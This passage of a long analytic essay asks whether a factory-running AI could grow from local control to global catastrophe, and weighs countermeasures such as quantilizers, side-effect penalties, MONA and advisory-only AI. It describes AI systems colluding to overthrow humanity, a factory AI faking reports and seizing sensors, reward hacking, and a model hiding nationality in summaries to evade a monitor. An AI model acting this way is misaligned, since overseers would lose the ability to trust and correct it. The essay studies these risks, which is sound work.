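*Separated networks* keep the computers that run machines apart from the office systems and the internet. *Least privilege* means giving each account only the permissions its job requires. Either would be enough to keep the AI from controlling the sister plant's furnaces. Once somebody noticed the extra permission, a technician could remove it in a few minutes.

| How control spreads | Separated networks | Least privilege |
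|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | Block it for machines on another network | Blocks it |
| Connections to other firms | Block it if data can only flow out of the machine network | Blocks it if the other firm applies it too |
| Instructions to other agents | Have little effect if the other agent is already inside its owner's network | Limits it to what the other agent may do |
| Contracts | Have no effect | Limits it only through purchasing authority |
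| New machines | Block it until someone connects the machine | Blocks it if only a person can add machines to the account |

CISA and its partner agencies recommend designs in which data leaves the machine network for an AI to analyze, without giving the AI permanent access to that network. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and keeping a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. They also warn that staff may lose the skills needed to run equipment manually. The later guidance on agents adds that systems should check permissions at each use, not just at startup, and that agents should be unable to change their own privileges or write to the logs of their actions.

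An independent safety controller on a furnace has its own thermometer and cuts the power at a set temperature, whatever the main controller is doing. A physical interlock does something similar with hardware, such as a switch that stops a spindle when its guard is open. The Triton malware showed that an attacker can tamper with a safety controller. A mechanical relief valve has no software to tamper with, but someone can still remove it or fit the wrong one.

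Neither device blocks any of the five ways in which control could spread. They limit temperature, pressure and speed, but have no effect on who gives the orders. An interlock could stop the factory AI from blowing up a foundry's furnace, but the AI could still use the furnace at a safe temperature to make castings for its own purposes. These devices are much better protection against a local disaster than against premise 5.

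A plant that followed all the official advice would probably not have a factory AI. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But the advice is voluntary, and the owner of a pump factory has commercial reasons, already described, to ignore some of it. According to an IBM study that Cross cites, only 37% of executives say they designed their governance to scale with the use of AI agents.

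### Varied and isolated equipment

Engineers may doubt that an AI running one factory could control machines elsewhere, because industrial equipment comes from thousands of manufacturers, uses incompatible communication protocols and often has no network connection. CISA's guidance lists these problems as obstacles even for owners who want AI in their plants. Older machines lack standard data formats, and an AI may respond too slowly for the controls. According to the same guidance, plants currently use language models mostly in business systems and simpler predictive models closer to the machines. Stuxnet also supports the objection, because it took great effort to develop and could damage only one kind of installation.

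Controlling machines outside the factory is difficult partly because skilled labor is expensive, and a highly capable AI would reduce that cost. Suppose an engineer needs two weeks to learn to operate each new kind of machine. Learning a thousand kinds would take one person 2,000 weeks, or about 40 years. If falling costs let the factory AI run 290 copies of itself on its cloud budget, they could do it in about seven weeks. But this assumes that the copies can learn everything from manuals and simulations. Some faults appear only when the real machine runs, and adding copies doesn't shorten the day a furnace might take to cool. The copies would also need permission to test other people's equipment.

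Variety may decline as well. Manufacturers are building AI and internet connections into more devices, and a firm that wants its factory AI to be useful will pay someone to connect its old lathes. Owners therefore have a business reason to remove the obstacles that CISA lists.

The objection applies least to control through contracts. The foundry's owner already knows how to run a 40-year-old furnace with no network connection and will do it for a paying customer, so the factory AI doesn't need to understand the furnace. However, wide control would then depend mostly on people who can stop cooperating. A worm that had taken over 1,000 furnaces would be hard to remove, but if 1,000 foundry owners had other customers, they could all stop work on the day they read something alarming in the news.

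It therefore seems that an AI could direct machines outside its scope, but it is much less likely that one could soon operate large numbers of them without human consent. No agent gained lasting control of industrial equipment in the AI incidents above. The objection would be much weaker if an agent gained such control at several unrelated plants. It would also be much weaker if suppliers began to let their own AI agents accept orders and start machines with no person involved, because the foundry's owner might then not know there was an order to refuse.

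## How a local failure could become a global catastrophe

In late July 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital made a mistake while updating the software that sent its orders to the stock market. When trading opened on August 1, the mistake activated a defective function that Knight had left in the code for years, and the software stopped registering when an order had been filled. It sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing just 212, according to the US market regulator, the SEC (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

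One of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, reports that orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to the software that placed orders, so exceeding the firm's limits did not stop the trading.

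Premise 6 is that the factory AI's gains can grow faster than people can correct it, and can reach a global scale. Knight's software made bad trades for 45 minutes before its owners stopped it, but the failure couldn't grow, because each loss left less money for more trades. To keep growing after people notice it, a failure has to bring in more than it uses up, and people have to be unable or unwilling to stop it. A factory AI that ordered castings by mistake would reach its $6 million limit and stop. One that made a profit on unauthorized work could use the profit to pay for more.

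### Twenty doublings

Suppose a system starts with a millionth of the world's industrial capacity and keeps doubling. Twenty doublings multiply its capacity by about a million, which gives it about as much as the whole world has today. The pump factory is close to that starting size. Its sales exceed its purchases by about $29 million a year, which is between one and two millionths of the roughly $17 trillion of value that manufacturing adds worldwide.

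How long this takes depends on the doubling time. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated industry could grow.

| Doubling time | Time for 20 doublings | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 years 4 months | None in heavy industry |
| 1 year | 20 years | Estimates for fully automated industry |
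| 6 years | 120 years | The latest doubling of the world's robots |
| 25 years | 500 years | A factory that adds 15% more machines every five years |

The doubling time also determines how much the system grows while people are responding. Suppose they notice it when it has 0.1% of world capacity, and they need two years to stop it. If it doubles every year, it reaches 0.4%. If it doubles every two months, it grows 4,096-fold, to about four times the world's present capacity.

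People have responded to recent incidents in much less time than the year it would take the machines to double in number. California barred Waymo from its freeways within a week of the November incident, and OpenAI took about two months to begin shutting down the activity on its agents' message board. This difference is reassuring as long as somebody notices the problem and has the authority to act.

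The table also assumes that industry in the rest of the world doesn't grow. If all industry, including the pump factory, doubles every year, the factory's share stays at about a millionth. If the factory AI doubles its capacity every ten months and everyone else takes twelve, it needs about a century to match their combined capacity. A system that expands alone must therefore keep growing much faster than its rivals, who can also buy capable AI.

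### Forethought's three stages

Forethought divides the growth of automated industry into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them as they work. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again.

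In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, and the number of robots doubles about once a year at first. In the third, microscopic machines do the building, and each doubling might take days or weeks. Forethought bases this estimate on biology, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

The one-year figure comes from two rough calculations. In the first, US factories produce about half the value of their own buildings and equipment each year, so they could copy themselves in about two years if they made nothing else. Better management by AI might cut that time by half or more. In the second, a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building the factories to make such robots would lengthen this to a year or two, but cheap AI labor would shorten it again.

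Both calculations assume today's machines and plentiful AI that can operate them as well as people can. Forethought says it has limited confidence in the results, and one of its appendices puts the first doublings at "a few years" instead.

Growth might then speed up. Forethought expects robots to become cheaper with experience, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. If the rate doubles after every three, and the first three doublings take a year each, then the next three take six months each, and all twenty doublings take about six years. The system would still be small for most of that time, which is when it would be easiest to stop.

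Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from better data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that show what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. He found that it would double about once a year. Today's economy can't grow this fast because extra factories would have no workers.

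The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy makes few of the machines that make other machines. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds construction delays and costlier mining, and estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years for factories that run day and night. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years, and 20 doublings take 44 years.

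Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, according to the person who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. Binder's calculation also describes a whole economy, with hundreds of industries in the right proportions. The pump factory makes no steel, chips or lathes, so it can't copy itself. The factory AI would have to buy nearly everything it needed to expand, and each seller could refuse.

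### Construction, energy, materials and chips

Known construction methods are too slow for a two-month doubling. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an old factory isn't much faster. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

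The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects faster growth. In a podcast episode that Luisa Rodriguez introduces, he suggests that superintelligent AI could convert the world's car factories to make robots and create a robot economy in months. The AI would have to convert all of those factories in less time than Ford took to convert one.

The supply of robots would also limit growth at first. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's output of reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. At 10 million a year, the factories would still need 40,000 to 120,000 human workers. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and a highly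 capable AI might expand production faster.

Energy sets another limit. A commenter on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a factory powered by solar panels can't copy itself until its panels have collected enough energy to make new ones, which takes on the order of a year with current panels. The resource appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the remaining oil could be enough to build a second economy of today's size, but not for a fivefold expansion. An economy that switched to solar power and batteries would double in about a year and a half.

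Metals are a smaller problem. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would force miners to use ore containing about 0.37%. Copper would cost more, but aluminum can replace it in most electrical uses.

Shortages of oil and copper would come too late to stop a system that started with a millionth of the world's manufacturing capacity. After 15 doublings it would have about 3%, roughly India's share, and could do great harm, yet it would have used very little of the world's copper. Only people or competition could stop it before then.

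Chips are different because an AI needs them from the first day and few firms can make them. The number of AI chips produced each year is roughly doubling, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. But AI Impacts, a research group, says the chips last only five to seven years, and that each step in making new ones depends on a few companies and on knowledge that is mainly in their employees' heads.

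In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, replies that chipmakers have good commercial reasons to train AI on what those workers know, and that very capable systems could work out much of the rest by experiment. If she is right, chipmakers will deliberately transfer their employees' knowledge to AI.

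### Whether an AI could lose human cooperation

*Industrial self-sufficiency* is the ability to maintain and expand machines, chips and power supply without human labor. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a stricter definition in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, under which a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died.

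The pump factory is very far from this. If everyone stopped cooperating with the factory AI tomorrow, the foundry would send no castings and the lathes would stop within days. The next bearing to overheat would not be replaced, because no repair firm would come. If the power company cut off the data center, the AI would stop running. Even with power, it would lose perhaps a sixth of its processors each year and could not replace them.

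An AI that still depends on human workers would undermine its own objective, whatever that is, by entering open conflict with people, because it needs them to keep working for it. An AI that controlled its own mines, power stations and chip plants would not need their cooperation, and people could no longer restrain it by threatening to stop work.

The definition is about total independence, but the number of people an AI still needs also matters. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with people it had coerced or persuaded. Lee doubts that the number will fall that far, because a mine in Chile needs someone there for the one percent of the job that a robot can't do, and countless other sites need someone too.

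Binder thinks that such leftover tasks would hardly slow growth. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran out. This is a good argument about growth, but it does not show that people would lose control. Workers who do a twentieth of the job can still stop all of it if nobody else can do their part. An economy could therefore grow explosively for years while people kept the power to shut it down. They might lose that power in the long run. In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the economy eventually automates all the work that is essential for growth and leaves people only some of the nonessential work.

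Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees less than a 10% chance of it in the next 20 and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They agree on many of the facts. She expects better AI to make clumsy robot bodies useful, while he points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. His example is a good guide to how long it takes to turn a working robot into a profitable business, but those robots had nothing like a highly capable AI to design, repair or manage them.

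A global catastrophe doesn't require self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly control the world while people still did some of its physical work, much as an occupying army can run a country whose people grow its food. An AI could also make a mistake that destroyed both its victims and itself, or set off something people had already built. In a story called "Flash War," two countries each have a system designed to detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction in one starts a war that kills everyone. That failure doesn't require factories or doublings, but it does require weapons connected to the faulty system, which a pump factory doesn't have.

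### One system, many copies or a whole economy

A single factory AI expanding by itself would need about 20 doublings, sellers who keep supplying it, an owner who lets it keep the profits, and a lead over rivals that lasts for years. Each new plant would be hard to hide, because it is large and has an address, a tax bill and neighbors. This path is the closest to the paperclip story and seems the least likely of the three, unless the AI invents something like the microscopic machines Forethought describes.

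Many copies acting together would start with a larger share of world manufacturing than a single copy would. If copies of one AI ran 10,000 factories the size of the pump factory, they would control between 1% and 2% of world manufacturing and need only six or seven doublings to match the present total. The factories' owners would have supplied the machines for ordinary commercial reasons.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could overpower humanity without being much smarter than people, because it could run as a very large number of copies. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumed that somebody would train the first AI with roughly human abilities around 2036, and estimated that the processors used for training could then run several hundred million copies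 for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent processors to run more copies.

Karnofsky supposes that AI systems, for whatever reason, work together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could dominate. He accepts that this objection answers many frightening stories about new technology, but argues that it fails if the AIs have more in common with one another than with their owners. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with people.

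The evidence on whether factory AIs would cooperate is mixed. OpenAI's agents pooled their work, but one of the vending machine models undercut its rivals. Factory AIs at two competing pump makers, each scored on its own sales, would have reasons to undercut each other too. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

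In the third path, people themselves hand most of industry over to AI, so it needs no doublings. Paul Christiano's 2021 story begins with AI running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. The early failures are small. In one, a factory's AI colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report even though there is no actual revenue. The owners respond sensibly by penalizing any result that later turns out to be false, adding more sensors and auditing the auditors.

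Each repair works, but it also trains the systems to make sure that nothing looks wrong. The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and people can judge them only by results. An inspector who takes a factory apart finds machines that nobody can explain, and has to ask another AI whether they make ordinary goods or weapons. Eventually the systems take control of the sensors and data centers, and the records still show that everything is fine.

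Christiano didn't present this as his best guess. He thought the story made the technical problem somewhat harder, and society more competent, than he expected. He estimated that going from a slightly strange world to the end would take between 3 and 30 years, but thought a slow version would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

At the pump factory, the same process could begin with an order for 5,000 pumps of an unusual size. The customer is an automated plant that makes cooling equipment for other automated plants. It pays on time, and the pump factory's manager approves the order without knowing what the pumps are for. Some years later, most orders are like this, and nobody at the factory can tell whether refusing one would protect anyone.

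The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, also from 2021. In it, companies adopt software that makes management decisions, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people cheap, excellent goods, so courts find no harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve humanity or only appease it. Eventually the firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

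Critch wrote several versions of this scenario, in which managers, engineers or banks automate first. They all end the same way because competition drives the outcome, so correcting one company or one AI changes little. A firm that slowed down to let people understand its decisions would lose its customers to faster competitors.

Competition can explain why firms automate, but not why they would harm their own shareholders. A fully automated firm with the right objective could compete just as well, and its owners would not want it to destroy their drinking water. The Production Web scenario therefore also requires either that many firms' systems have objectives that depart from their owners' intentions, as in premise 3, or that the harm falls on people who don't own the firms, as with ordinary pollution.

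### Firms that already maximize profit

Large companies resemble the feared AI in that they pursue a narrow goal, gather resources and outlive the people who run them. The biggest sell thousands of times as much as the pump factory, yet none has taken over the world. If one overcharges, a rival takes its customers. Courts make it pay for damage, regulators can fine or close it, and banks stop lending to it. After the trading disaster, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an outside consultant to review its controls.

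The factory AI would start out weaker than any of these companies. It owns nothing, and its owner can replace it or sell the factory. Governments have closed businesses much larger than a pump maker without understanding every machine inside, since an inspector can turn off the gas without knowing why a furnace is running. These restraints have worked reasonably well against firms with far more money and better lawyers, so anyone who accepts premise 6 has to explain why they would fail against AI.

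One check on an ordinary company is its employees, who can refuse an order, tell a newspaper or stay at home. Most of them would also have to live with any damage the company caused. In Project Vend, an employee objected to the onion contract. A fully automated firm has no employees to object, and its rivals, auditors and banks might use copies of the same AI and miss the same problems.

The existing restraints have also failed for long periods when a harmful product was profitable and useful. Doctors warned about lead in gasoline in the 1920s, but at least one country still sold it for cars until 2021. Leaded gasoline lasted that long because it ran engines well and the harm fell mainly on other people, whereas Knight's failure ended after 45 minutes because Knight itself bore most of the loss. A factory AI whose customers depended on its pumps would be harder to shut down than one that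 had simply gone wrong.

Binder doubts that regulation could stop automated growth everywhere, because a country or state that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. He also warns that governments have treated citizens well partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that automation would reduce this need. Still, even a government that wants fast growth has strong reason to shut down an AI it no longer controls. It can usually close a dangerous factory on its own territory without other countries' agreement, whereas banning the whole industry would require nearly every country to agree. The comparison with companies is therefore a strong objection to a story about one runaway factory, but a weaker one to Christiano's and Critch's stories, in which nobody can tell which factory to close.

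### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and reject the picture of it as something like a separate species. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

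Their prediction rests on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products, and *diffusion*, when people and firms adopt the products and reorganize around them. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and useful products, and says that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. The AI-run businesses of November 2026 all lost money, which fits this view.

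Factories have usually been slow to change. Owners needed about 40 years to reorganize their plants around electric motors, and unstaffed plants did not become common after Fanuc's of 2003. If AI takes decades to spread through industry, people will see thousands of small failures before any system controls much. Insurers will raise prices, courts will decide who pays, and engineers will learn which permissions to withhold. The number of doublings then matters little, because firms and governments can correct the technology between doublings.

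In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means making society better able to withstand and recover from failures, whatever their cause. A city with spare pumps, manual valves and a second supplier can cope when the factory AI fails, even if nobody knows the AI's goals.

Binder replies that diffusion would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly available skilled employees than like cars or trains, because firms would not need to redesign the work around them. People have already adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet. A 2026 essay, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, but the reason for its popularity has no bearing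 on whether it is true.

Both sides may be right about different things, because AI could take over a factory's decisions long before robots take over its physical work. A company can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but replacing 200 lathes takes years. In the meantime, people would still run and repair the machines, and the AI would depend on their cooperation. This delay helps only if people use it well, but in Christiano's story they have years and spend them adding checks that they understand less and less.

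### Carlsmith's estimates

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 paper by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, gives a probability for each step of its argument. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and all of them cover the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts at a high level, at an affordable cost | 65% |
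| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the individual steps multiply to about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These are one person's judgments, made before ChatGPT was released, when the first step looked much less certain than it does now.

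The fifth step is the closest to premise 6, although it requires a permanent loss of power and premise 6 requires only a global catastrophe. Even assuming a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith thought people would more likely than not regain control. Lowering his estimate for this step from 40% to 10% would reduce the total to about 1.3%, and raising it to 80% would increase the total to about 10%.

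Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are newer, but they are about self-sufficiency rather than catastrophe, and their medians are at least 40 years apart. Cotra has suggested research that could narrow the gap. Researchers could list every job involved in making chips, generating power and maintaining data centers, record which ones people still do, and repeat the survey each year. If the number of people needed stayed in the tens of millions while AI improved, Carlsmith's 40% would look too high. If it fell to a few thousand, 40% might be too low.

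## Limits on goals, actions and spending

Carlsmith's percentages would change if developers built AI systems differently or owners gave them less freedom. Several proposals are meant to keep the factory AI useful while removing its reasons or opportunities to go far beyond its job. Making any one of the six premises false would block this route to a global catastrophe.

### Quantilizers

The highest-scoring plan out of millions may score well because of an effect the score doesn't measure. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market whether or not it causes a crash. MIRI's Jessica Taylor proposed building a *quantilizer* instead, which picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction *q* of ordinary plans.

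At the pump factory, the ordinary plans could be monthly plans of the kind that competent plant managers write. The factory AI predicts what each would cost and, if *q* is 0.01, picks one at random from the cheapest 1%. Each plan in that group becomes 100 times as likely as it would be if a manager were choosing, and the AI never picks any other plan. Since no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, the following holds for any harm that can't be less than zero:

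expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from ordinary plans

If one ordinary plan in a billion leads to disaster, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most one in ten million. Like the guarantee for pessimistic agents, this guarantee covers disasters that nobody has thought of. It mainly weakens premise 2, because the AI can rarely choose a plan that managers would almost never write, though the AI's objective can still be wrong.

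An essay on the forum LessWrong, *when to use quantilization*, explains why the method is efficient. Of all the rules that never make a plan more than 1/*q* times as likely, quantilizing achieves the highest expected score. The owner then only has to choose *q*. If the costs of ordinary plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% of the monthly $7.6 million, the options look like this:

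| *q* | Average monthly saving | Most that expected harm can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the managers) | None | 1 |
| 0.1 | $133,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | $203,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | $256,000 | 1,000 |

Going from 0.01 to 0.001 saves another $53,000 a month and allows ten times the risk.

The bound is useful only if the ordinary plans are extremely safe, and the owner can't check this from experience. A century of records from a thousand factories would cover 1.2 million monthly plans, far too few to detect a one-in-a-billion danger. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem with quantilizers. The ordinary plans must be safe to pick from at random, and a random plan from the top 1% must also be good enough to do the job.

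A language model could supply the ordinary plans by imitating managers, but its training text also describes people who break into servers to mine cryptocurrency. If one imitated plan in 10,000 involved something similar and saved money, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 could choose such plans one time in 100. The protection comes from the plans being ordinary, so drawing equally from all possible outcomes would not help. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the counting arguments about power to quantilizers that draw this way.

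Repeated use weakens the bound. If the AI quantilizes each of its 146,000 decisions a year separately, and the bound for each is one in ten million, the bound for the year is about 1.5%. Across 10,000 such factories, the bound reaches 100% and so guarantees nothing.

Risk can also compound across separate decisions. Suppose a disaster requires five particular choices in a row, and managers would make each one independently with a probability of one in 1,000. The probability that they make all five is one in 10<sup>15</sup>. If the AI quantilizes each choice separately, the probability of each can rise to one in ten, and that of the whole sequence to one in 100,000. If the AI instead quantilizes a whole month's plan at once, the risk rises at most 100-fold, but the plan must then specify in advance how to respond to events such as an overheating bearing.

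*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to scores that are sometimes wrong. For example, there might be 10,000 ways to run the factory. In one of them the AI edits its own cost figures and gets a perfect score, while 100 honest ones score at least 0.99. An AI that maximizes its score edits the figures. If it instead picks at random from all the ways that score at least 0.99, it edits them only about 1% of the time. However, the simplest agent in that paper visits every state at least once before it chooses, and at the pump factory that would include bursting the test rig.

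### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to subtract points when the AI changes the world more than its job requires. The two best-known versions measure change differently.

*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalizes an AI for making states of the world harder to reach. It compares the present with a *baseline*, such as how things would be if the AI had done nothing, and averages the losses in reachability over all states. If the factory AI drives the only nearby foundry out of business, every state in which the factory has a local supplier becomes harder to reach, so the penalty is large. Making states easier to reach isn't penalized, so the AI could rent a thousand processors without penalty.

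*Attainable utility preservation* does count gains. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, develops the method. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the job, and estimates how well the AI could achieve each one after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference, whether the AI's ability has gone up or down. Here is an invented example with values from 0 to 1:

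| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After ordering castings | After renting 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the weather | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Win at chess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Make garden tools | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Average change | | 0.01 | 0.15 |

If ordering the castings adds 0.05 to the AI's main score, it is still worth 0.04 after the penalty. If renting the processors adds 0.02, it is worth −0.13 after the penalty, so the AI doesn't rent them. Premise 4 relies on compute being useful for many goals, and the penalty counts that usefulness against renting it. The AI would then have less reason to use the opportunities described in premise 5. In Turner's experiments, the method made agents more careful in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple patterns grow and collide. The experiments did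 not test agents that could order from suppliers or rent cloud computing.

Each choice of baseline causes a different problem. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started work, the AI loses points for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the AI, the AI can gain points by canceling the effects of its own work. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI that builds a house and then keeps the owner out, because a family living there would change the world more than an empty house would. A factory AI might similarly prefer that nobody install the pumps it ships.

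Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the AI's reason to cancel the effects of its earlier actions. But once the AI has set something harmful in motion, the harm becomes part of the baseline, so the AI loses nothing by letting it continue. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define in a factory. If the AI stops acting while a furnace is heating, the furnace may overheat, and if it orders no castings, production stops within days.

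The factory's 40,000 pumps a month drain basements and supply hospitals, and a strong enough penalty on the AI's effects would stop it from making any. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting whatever follows from achieving the goal, such as a family moving into a house the AI was asked to build, though they acknowledge that some of those effects could also be unwanted. The owner could start with a heavy penalty and lower it until pumps begin to ship. But shipping 40,000 pumps may change the world more than renting a few hundred processors, so a penalty light enough to allow the pumps could also allow the AI to rent the processors.

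### MONA

The pump factory's owner might, for good reasons, move from weekly to yearly scores and so train the AI to plan further ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend something close to the opposite for very capable systems. Their method, from Google DeepMind, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," and it changes what training rewards at each step:

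ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval

The overseer judges whether the step looks useful for the future, without waiting to see what happens. The AI can still learn to replace a worn bearing before it fails, because a plant manager would approve of that. But it gets no reward for a first step whose only benefit comes from a trick ten steps later, unless the overseer can see why the step is good. MONA therefore targets premise 3, especially *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps together earn a high score in an unwanted way.

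Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small experiments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. In the first step, the model earned points for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured score was high while its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code, even though both models were rewarded by the same rules at each step.

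In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One summary said a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent had "a very low debt-to-income ratio," while another warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little money left over. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

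In the third test, a simulated agent monitored by a camera had to push one box into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in, scoring twice, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

These experiments are good evidence that the method does what its theory predicts, but the language tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three experiments so that cheating would be rewarded. In a further test, the hidden signals about nationality returned when the researchers computed approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The owner of the pump factory might make the same mistake by scoring each plan with the factory's simulator.

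MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. The AI still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the step they are evaluating. MONA also doesn't remove goals that the AI picked up elsewhere in its training.

MONA could greatly reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough. A factory AI trained this way could be better than its managers at carrying out ideas they understand, but it would miss good ideas they don't understand, which may be much of what the owner is paying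 for.

### An AI that only advises

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors made a more radical proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world and take no actions. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, with a probability for each, and another would use those theories to answer questions. When the evidence fits several theories, its answer would reflect all of them instead of just one.

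At the pump factory, an engineer could ask why castings from one foundry keep cracking. The system might answer that there is a 70% chance the metal cools too fast and a 25% chance the sand molds are damp, and suggest a measurement that would tell the two apart. The engineer would then decide whether to take the measurement. Premise 1 fails because the system has no authority over purchasing, machines or freight. If the system works as designed, premise 4 also fails, because a system without an objective has no use for more processors.

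The owner would lose most of the speed that made the factory AI attractive, because people would have to make all 400 of the day's decisions instead of reviewing them.

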